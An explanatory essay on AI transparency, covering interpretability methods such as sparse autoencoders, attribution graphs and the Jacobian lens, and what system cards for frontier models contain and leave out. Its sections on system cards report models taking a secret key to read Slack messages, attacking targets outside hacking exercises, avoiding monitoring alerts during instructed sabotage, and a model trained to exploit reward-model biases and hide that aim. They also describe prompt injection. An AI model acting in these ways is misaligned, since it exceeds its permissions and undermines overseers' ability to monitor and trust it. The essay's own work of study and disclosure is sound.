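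The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 shows who benefits from technical disclosure. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, and a paper on its methods, but not its training data or full training code. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained the model to answer questions on subjects that China censors, and published the altered weights. It could test for evasive answers and remove them through retraining without knowing which of the 671 billion weights produced them. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, began reconstructing the missing data and code. Most people could learn nothing directly from the weights, but if DeepSeek had claimed that R1 discussed Chinese politics freely, any laboratory with enough computing power could have shown them that the claim was false.

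A dump can be useful in this way without being public. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, the person scored gets the readable explanation, while the authority or court can get the secret formula in order to decide how much she may see. An authority that has the formula could also run her data through it to check whether the explanation was true.

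## Turning a network's weights into a readable account

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce a readable account of a model from its weights and its activity, the numbers each layer passes on as the model processes text. They split the activity into parts, trace how the parts affect one another, and name them in ordinary words. Each step makes the account easier to read but omits some information, and researchers have measured much of this loss.

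### Rewriting activity as a few features

A network's neurons, its individual computing units, are hard to name because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that looks for better parts. Its encoder rewrites the activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up one stored pattern for each number that isn't zero. Researchers call the entries in the list features, and many features correspond to something a person can recognise. Training usually minimises

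‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*<sub>*i*</sub>|,

where *x* is the activity, *x̂* the rebuilt version and *z*<sub>*i*</sub> the strength of feature *i*. The first term is the reconstruction error, a measure of lost fidelity. The second penalises activity among the features, because a person can follow a few active features more easily than hundreds. A larger λ gives a shorter list and a worse reconstruction.

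Developers can improve both by giving the autoencoder more features to choose from, but this can go too far. With one feature for every possible text, only one would ever be active and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the list would merely say which text the model had read. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore proposed choosing the autoencoder with the shortest total description among those that rebuild the activity equally well. If *L*<sub>0</sub> features out of *D* are active and each strength takes *B* bits to write down, the description needs at most about

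*L*<sub>0</sub> × (*B* + log<sub>2</sub> *D*) bits,

since it has to say which features are active as well as how strongly. Their example is GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with *B* = 7. The figures are for one token, a word or piece of a word.

| Description of GPT-2's activity | Numbers to send | Features to choose from | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activity | 768 | none | 5,376 |
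| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257<sup>128</sup> | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied *B* by log<sub>2</sub> *D* instead of adding the two. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way. They acknowledge that the comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activity while the other two methods lose nothing. The count also leaves out the dictionary of features, which a computer needs to receive only once, but a human reader would have to learn what the 25,000 features mean.

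Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. When many features were active, each was a dot or a fragment of a line. When very few were active, the features looked like whole digits copied from the training pictures. The autoencoder with the shortest description fell between these two, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but they judged the features by eye and did not test whether readers could do more with the strokes than with the other features.

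Minimizing description length can also discourage needless feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one general feature with many specific ones. One language model's autoencoder had dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Suppose two unrelated concepts each occur in 10% of texts. With one feature for each concept, an average of 0.2 features are active per text. With three features, for the first concept alone, the second alone and both together, the average falls to 0.19. A rule based only on sparsity therefore favors three features. But using three lengthens the description from about 0.938 to 0.954 bits per text, so the proposed rule favors two. If the concepts nearly always occurred together, the third feature would shorten the description and be worth having.

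### The replacement model

A list of features shows what is active in a network but not how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a way to trace these steps. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder's features read the activity at one layer and predict the outputs of the network's multi-layer perceptron components at that layer and later ones.

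The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 active per token. Larger transcoders had lower errors without more active features, so researchers can reduce the error by spending more to train larger ones.

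Replacing the original components with the transcoder produces a replacement model, a surrogate like the decision trees that Trepan built to imitate neural networks, but with millions of features. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. An explanation of the replacement alone would therefore describe a model that chose a different next token on half of these prompts.

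To study one prompt, they therefore add an error term at each layer, equal to whatever the transcoder missed there. They also fix the network's attention, which determines how much each position in the text draws on the others, at its original values. The repaired replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The outputs would match however poor the features were, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. The explanation leaves out more when more of the computation runs through the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

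### Attribution graphs and what pruning removes

Ameisen and colleagues draw the repaired model's steps as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has the value

*A* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is the strength of the earlier feature and *w* the weight connecting it to the later one. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph showed features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leading to features that promote the right letters in the right places, and these led to "DAG".

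A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score, roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from nodes still in the graph and not from error terms. They pruned the graph for another acronym to four sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
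| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by 4 points, while removing the last 28 lowers it by 12, about ten times as much per node. A reader could ignore the first group and lose little. The default setting still leaves 55 nodes for one short answer, and graphs of other prompts often keep hundreds.

People then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the parts that seem most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary features such as "this is a maths problem". Leaving them out is sensible in a diagram, but it means the completeness scores apply to the pruned graph and there is no score for the diagram most readers see.

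Researchers check a graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 shows one path that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size but added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, but by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. The two paths are probably real, but the account of how they combine is not quite right.

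Across many prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The agreement was much worse over longer chains. One layer after a change, the repaired replacement and the original still responded in similar directions, but their differences grew with each further layer.

Some of the graphs' clarity may come from misrepresenting the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the cross-layer transcoder with an older design that gives each layer its own transcoder. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with the older design and 2.3 with the newer one. On another prompt, the older design showed a chain of seven steps made entirely of features for Copenhagen, which the newer one collapsed into features at the first layer. If the original model builds up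 "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" gradually, with each reinforcing the other, the shorter graph hides this.

### When the graph misses the answer

An attribution graph can also be accurate and still skip the step that a reader wants explained. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B when asked in which of three years the Second World War ended. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature had marked the token after "(B)" as relevant, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. That step depended on attention, which the method held fixed and so did not explain. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs.

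The error terms can also hide what caused a response. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software in text garbled with odd capitals and misplaced letters. The model refused, but nearly every node on the garbled text was an error term, so nobody could trace what had led to the refusal. This failure is worrying because people trying to get around a model's refusals often write unusual prompts.

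Knowledge Atlas, a collection of notes on AI research, reports that the method yielded a satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. The figure is second-hand and "satisfying" is a matter of judgement, but at that rate the method is better suited to exploring a model than to certifying it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing the model's steps. The release lets people outside the company make graphs for models with published weights. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, reports replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

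### Reading activity as single words

A newer method gives up the diagram and produces a list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in activity would affect the model's final layer, at the current position and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers *J* for that layer. They read the activity *h* with the formula

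lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*)).

Here norm rescales the result, *W* is the part of the model that turns its final layer's output into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such activity would make the model more likely to output, on average.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. The swap is stronger evidence than the readout alone because it shows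 that the model uses the pattern.

The patterns the lens can read account for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activity, and the typical share for an individual concept was 6 to 7%. But when the researchers swapped this part of one concept for the corresponding part of another, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% or so did so in only 5%. A reader who wants to know what the model can report therefore loses much less by relying on the lens than its share of the variance suggests.

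For other questions, the missing part matters a great deal. When the model continued a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. The model had used the grammatical category without the lens showing it, so a reader can't conclude from a word's absence that the model isn't using the idea.

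The lens's list also doesn't show how its words are related. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that the model is counting a spider's legs. A concept that takes several tokens to name may appear in pieces or not at all. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and most readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are noise.

Even a partial list can reveal something that doesn't show in the output. The researchers examined a model that others had trained to exploit known biases in reward models (the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training) and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" kept appearing among the top 25 words, even for unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never did for an ordinary version of the model. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an inspector who didn't would have had to notice them among unremarkable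 words such as "chat" and "assistant".

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The lens produces words automatically, but the features in an attribution graph have to be named. Usually a person or a language model reads texts in which a feature was active and writes a label such as "sports". To score the label, a tester asks another person or model to use it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, then compares the predictions with the recorded activity. This process is slow, and the scores are hard to use during training to improve the features, so researchers train for sparsity and hope that this produces understandable features.

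An inaccurate label for a feature can still score well. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", judging by the text that followed it, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Suppose somebody tests the wrong label on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the feature is active whichever number comes first. The label predicts activity for the 1,000 sums that end in 5, but the feature is active for only 200 of them. The label is therefore right for 92% of all the sums but wrong for 80% of those where it predicts activity. Because the feature is inactive for 9,800 sums, a label that always predicted inactivity would score 98%. The tester has to check separately the sums where the feature is active and those where the label predicts activity.

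The researchers caught this mistake because they could run every sum. Nobody can list every text relevant to a feature that concerns refusals, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling such features to be much harder. They say their interpretations are typically much too coarse to account for a feature's exact activity. A label can also be too narrow. One feature they grouped under "Michael Jordan" was more active on the word "synergy".

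Sometimes a feature is at the wrong level of generality. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". Several features could naturally be labelled "say 'during'", but none was active for all twelve prompts. In a related problem, a specific feature handles some of the cases a general one would otherwise cover, which can leave the general feature representing something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". A smaller transcoder tends to have more general features, but it captures less of the model's computation. Grouping related features by hand avoids that loss, although it takes a lot of work and may discard differences that matter for another prompt.

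Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents a method for describing a network's internal activity in text without a fixed set of features. One copy of Claude turns the activity into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. Nobody knows what the activity really means, so the method uses the quality of the reconstruction as an indirect check on the description. It helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

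The check applies to the description as a whole, so a false sentence could survive if the second copy ignored it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that methods producing free text may invent details with no basis in the activity. These details are hard to identify from the text alone. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* discusses a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is unlikely to be a true account of the computation, but the paper doesn't call it false, because the model could have been using something related to dogs.

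### Proving how much an explanation accounts for

All these scores depend on which inputs or changes the researchers try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by using them to prove how well a model performs. They trained 151 tiny networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. They gave more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copied the number that got the most attention.

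A proof here consists of a program that calculates a figure *b* from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, *b* can't be higher than the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs gives the exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of the mechanism, but it takes the most computation.

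Knowing the mechanism allows shortcuts. The order of the numbers hardly affects these networks, so the program can assume the worst order and skip the rest. Gross and colleagues also prove that a network which handles certain simpler lists correctly must handle mixtures of them correctly. If the input is 50, 3, 17, 20, the program can check lists in which 50 and 20 appear with only the 3 or only the 17. Shorter proofs also treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group. Each proof assumes that whatever the explanation doesn't cover is as harmful as possible.

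| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> (about 141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use the network's separate paths and ignore order | 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of the number | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the effects | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

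In theory, shorter explanations trade fidelity for simplicity along a curve, and this work measures points on such a curve for real networks. The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The next makes the proof only 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points, because the explanation is not exactly true of the network and the proof has to allow for every difference.

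Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher in networks where the simple rule about larger numbers accounted for more of the attention pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced it.

A high guarantee from a short proof is very good evidence for an explanation, since a false explanation cannot push *b* above the true accuracy. A low guarantee is harder to interpret because it also depends on the algebra. The last two rows of the table use much the same account of the mechanism, but cleverer algebra doubles the guarantee. Proof length is also only a proxy for intelligibility. A calculation with two million steps is too long for a person to read, but "it finds the largest number and copies it" takes a few seconds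 to understand.

The method has not scaled because small errors add up in the proof. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects in a network, each shifting the output by up to 0.01 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 0.1. Without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 1, which may be enough to change every answer. Gross and colleagues met this problem even in their one-layer networks. The error stayed small when they simplified a single table describing attention, but when they simplified each of the tables that multiply together to produce it, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the guarantee became worthless. Multiplying the tables out in full would have shown that the errors don't build up, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work.

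A large language model has many layers, and components that these networks lacked. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why random errors don't build up in a network. If so, a short account of a large model could be nearly right but have no short proof. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behavior, which might work for larger models but would not rule out rare inputs on which the errors do add up.

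## What a system card contains

Nobody can yet translate a large model's weights into a complete, readable account, so most people who want to learn about a model read its system card. System cards developed from a much shorter format designed for much simpler models.

### From a page or two to hundreds

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A card would state, in a page or two, who built the model, what it was for, what data they used, and how often it made mistakes with different groups of people. In one of their examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs, a reader could see whether it did worse on older men than on young women. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) still treats this proposal as the conceptual baseline for such documents.

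A product often combines several models with rules and filters, and a card for one model doesn't cover how they work together. In 2022 Meta published a system card that explained to ordinary users how the whole system for ranking posts in their Instagram feeds works. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a 60-page report published in March 2023, was mainly about the model's dangers. It described what outside experts had got an early version of the model to do, and how far the released version still did it. Today's system cards resemble OpenAI's much more than Meta's.

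Developers don't use the names "system card" and "model card" consistently. xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) "this model card" in the introduction. The company's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers similar subjects, including misuse and dangerous capabilities.

Cards have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without one, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April, but that Google had still not published it a week later. The card appeared weeks after the model, and *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager".

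### One card, part by part

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026 when the company began releasing the model, is a good example of the current form. It opens with seven claims about safety, most of them comparisons with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One is unfavourable: Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI's shorter page, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, repeats claims from this list and links to the full card.

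**Training.** This part is two short paragraphs, which don't name a dataset or give a size. OpenAI trained Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach the model to reason before it answers.

The content safety section covers how Astra responds to requests involving subjects such as self-harm or violence. OpenAI built the main test from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns readers not to take the error rates as typical of ordinary use. A separate part covers health advice. Graders tend to reward long answers, so on its test for clinical use OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Sol's adjusted score was 60.5.

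**Robustness** tests measure whether people can trick the model into misbehaving. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's own test. The security company Gray Swan, using 1,810 attacks of its own, estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. Gray Swan's figure for Astra is higher than OpenAI's partly because it measures the chance of success within 15 attempts. An attack that works 0.21% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap is presumably because Gray Swan's attacks were harder to resist.

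The alignment tests check whether a model oversteps its instructions without anyone tricking it into doing so. In one, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and left a tempting shortcut in a part of the system they were not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with each model producing the next response. A monitoring program flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

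The next part is about monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI asked the models to reason in unusual ways, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed these instructions in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI considers this a concern because a model that can control how its reasoning looks may also be able to hide something in it.

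**Dangerous capabilities.** OpenAI compares the model with thresholds that it calls High and Critical. It rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in the ability to improve AI systems. The biology results show how much a rating can depend on a scoring rule. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the threshold is the experts' score of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it often refused to answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, in case the model knew the answer and withheld it, which adds 16 correct answers and raises the score to 90%. The rule is cautious, but 90% is an upper bound on what the model knows, so quoting it as a test result would overstate Astra's knowledge.

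**Outside testing.** The UK's AI Security Institute simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version. The card reports the testers' reservations, including Apollo's view that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way.

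**Safeguards.** OpenAI encrypts the stored model and monitors all of Astra's work with tools, both inside the company and for customers. The internal monitoring can alert staff who are able to stop the work. OpenAI also instructed Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of the company's systems, and reports that the model sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent kind of alert.

The change log in OpenAI's system card for Astra lists changes on three dates in the card's first month. On 9 September OpenAI added warnings about the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly, and added an appendix on two further models. On 29 September it added an appendix on a product built on Astra. Citations of the card therefore need a date as well as a title, because versions from before 22 September contain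 health scores that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

### Two documents for Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI puts nearly everything in one long card, whereas Google now divides the material between documents. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as providing "essential information", and a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers severe risks. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, the safety reports contain full results and the model cards contain summaries. Sometimes even essential information is in another model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the hardware, the software and the processing of training data.

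The division between model card and safety report is most extreme for Gemini 4 Argon, whose model card has 14 pages and whose safety report has 217. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to its safety two weeks later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents at length on his blog thezvi, read both the model card and the safety report.

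The two documents differ greatly on dangerous capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, in the model card's summary Google cannot rule out that Argon reaches various thresholds. In the long report, Google names three thresholds that the model may be approaching if nothing is done to restrain it: significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, information useful for biological weapons, and the ability to undermine or evade human oversight. The first two are Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) reserves for the threats that need the strictest management. The third is a Tracked Capability Level, a category Google added in April 2026.

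Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on pages 21 to 31. The headings there include how an attacker might use the model, the assessment against each kind of threshold, testing by outsiders, and whether the model might have underperformed on purpose. A customer can learn from the short card whether Google has concerns, but a regulator who wants to know whether those concerns are justified needs these pages of the report.

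Even a 217-page report may not tell readers enough. Mowshowitz often found scores that the report gave no way to interpret. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon won every time. Each comparison could be accurate and the overall impression still too favourable. He also wanted more detail on the safeguards, but Google keeps its account of them vague to protect trade secrets.

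### Half a million words and a trading card

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards, collected with supporting pages in September 2026. Together, the cards and pages contain roughly 476,000 words, or about 33 hours of reading at 240 words a minute. The paper puts the average system card at about 30,700 words. That average probably leaves out the shorter model cards, since 22 documents of that length would contain about 675,000 words.

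They give four reasons why models are hard to compare. The first is the length of the cards. Second, the cards do different jobs. Some concentrate on capabilities and others on safety, and two companies that report the same test may have run it with different tools or on different questions. Third, the best models now score close to the maximum on several familiar tests, so small differences mean little, and replacing the tests prevents comparison with older models. Fourth, some of the most important properties are the hardest to measure, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They add that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, though xAI had published shorter cards before.

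Campsie and colleagues then tried to fit the most useful findings about each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The resulting website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has 28 of these cards. Astra's lists the length of the original system card as 28,000 words, or about two hours of reading, and the model's "CAP" as 99. Its two-sentence summary lists advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games as strengths, and includes the caveat that tests on business processes "still leave substantial work unfinished".

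The trading card is quick to read and includes at least one weakness, which is more than many launch announcements do. But it shows a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out games it has never seen, with only the label "human-relative efficiency". That doesn't tell a reader what tools or settings the model had. Campsie and colleagues themselves warn that differences in tools and settings can make two models' scores on the same test hard to compare, so a reader who compared the 99.9 with another model's score could draw the wrong conclusion.

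### What the cards leave out

Mamirov and colleagues examined the documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% had any information on safety tests and about 20% had any on interpretability.

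The study also scored the public documentation of 50 models on a 100-point scale. A program searched the web for each item, and three language models judged by majority vote whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. The evaluation cost less than $3 in total. Leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic got about 80%, while most others were below 60%. The models lost the most points on deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety, which are worth 4 points each.

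| Item | Points lost by 50 models | Share of the 200 available |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 148 | 74% |
| Hallucinations | 124 | 62% |
| Child safety | 116 | 58% |

These scores measure whether a developer wrote about a subject, so a detailed but wrong account would get full marks. The program may also have missed some documents. The ranking of the gaps is probably more reliable than any one company's score.

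Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on more specific disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from the index's December 2025 edition, credits Google with naming its web crawlers and explaining how a website can opt out of them. Google listed the kinds of data it used for training, such as web documents, code and video, but declined to give details "for security reasons". Stanford marked the public datasets as not disclosed. The Astra card's two paragraphs on training would not show which public datasets were used either.

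System cards also have gaps in their coverage of the system around the model. Mamirov and colleagues complain that many cards are too general to act on, though a modern product may depend on a chain of models and datasets. Their own scorecard gives safeguards only 4 points out of 100. The Astra card describes safeguards, but many of its test results are for the model without them.

| Test in the Astra card | What was in place |
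|---|---|
| Difficult content requests | Model alone |
| Users under 18 | Model with its protections for under-18s |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) | Model alone |
| Gray Swan's prompt injections | Version with safeguards on |
| Obeying restrictions | Model alone |
| Workplace tasks | Both with and without a policy on asking the user first |

OpenAI sensibly tests the model alone to make sure its underlying behaviour is acceptable even if a filter fails. But customers use the whole system, which can behave differently. In the workplace tasks, Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases without the policy, and Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra, the new model, is better either way, but its advantage is 15.4 percentage points without the policy and only 5.0 with it. A customer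 who saw only the first pair of rates would therefore expect about three times too much improvement from upgrading.

### What the law requires

Developers of the most capable models now have legal reasons to write these reports. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" send the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on each such model, normally by the time they release it. The office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company can omit anything from the summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

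Companies have organised their internal rules along similar lines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on model reporting and sets risk tiers for the four risks that the Code singles out: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, based its sample policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), mainly on the Code. Its headings include the contents of model reports, updates to them and independent outside assessors.

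California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may include all this in a system card or model card. They may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

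New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mostly follows California's law, but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state.

Much of what a system card contains falls outside these rules. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A chatbot that gives one patient bad advice or talks to a child about sex does not meet that definition. A company can therefore mostly omit hallucinations and child safety from its report without breaking California's law. These are two of the three largest gaps that Mamirov and colleagues found.

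## What a system card can and cannot show about behaviour

Whatever the law requires, most people read a system card to find out how a model will behave when they use it. The card gives them test results instead. For example, Astra never attacked the shortcut that OpenAI had planted in its hacking exercises. A customer who concludes that Astra will stay within its instructions at her company is making six assumptions:

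1. The version OpenAI tested is the one she will use, with the same safeguards.
2. The test inputs resemble hers.
3. The model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work.
4. The sample is large enough to reveal rare failures.
5. The graders, human or automatic, are right.
6. OpenAI reported what it found.

A false assumption can make a model look worse as well as better. For instance, a test run without the released product's filters can make that product look more dangerous than it is.

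### Which version, with which safeguards

OpenAI notes at the end of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it ran its tests in a research environment or through the API, and that ChatGPT may respond slightly differently because its hidden instructions and tools are different. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparisons also differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In the system card, OpenAI adds that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at their launch.

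Small differences like these can noticeably change a result. OpenAI has published three figures for how often Sol attacked the planted shortcut: 48.2% in the launch post, 55.4% in the card, and 59.6% in an appendix of 22 September, after slightly updating the test. It is not obvious why the launch post's figure is lower than the card's. Astra's figure was zero every time, so the two models rank the same whichever figure is used, but Sol's rate is not exact to a decimal place.

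Developers can also make mistakes in setting up a test, as OpenAI did with the health scores it corrected on 22 September. The card now gives Astra 64.7 on the test for clinical use, while the launch post gives 63.4. If 63.4 is the uncorrected score, the mistake understated Astra's lead over Sol, which scored 60.5, by nearly a third. The error was small and made the new model look worse, but readers of the card could hardly have detected it in the 19 days before the correction.

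Outside testers often work with yet another version. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed. Breaking in was easier than it would be at a well-defended company because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI also thinks the results show only the models' minimum capabilities, and better tools or a human guide might have improved the results.

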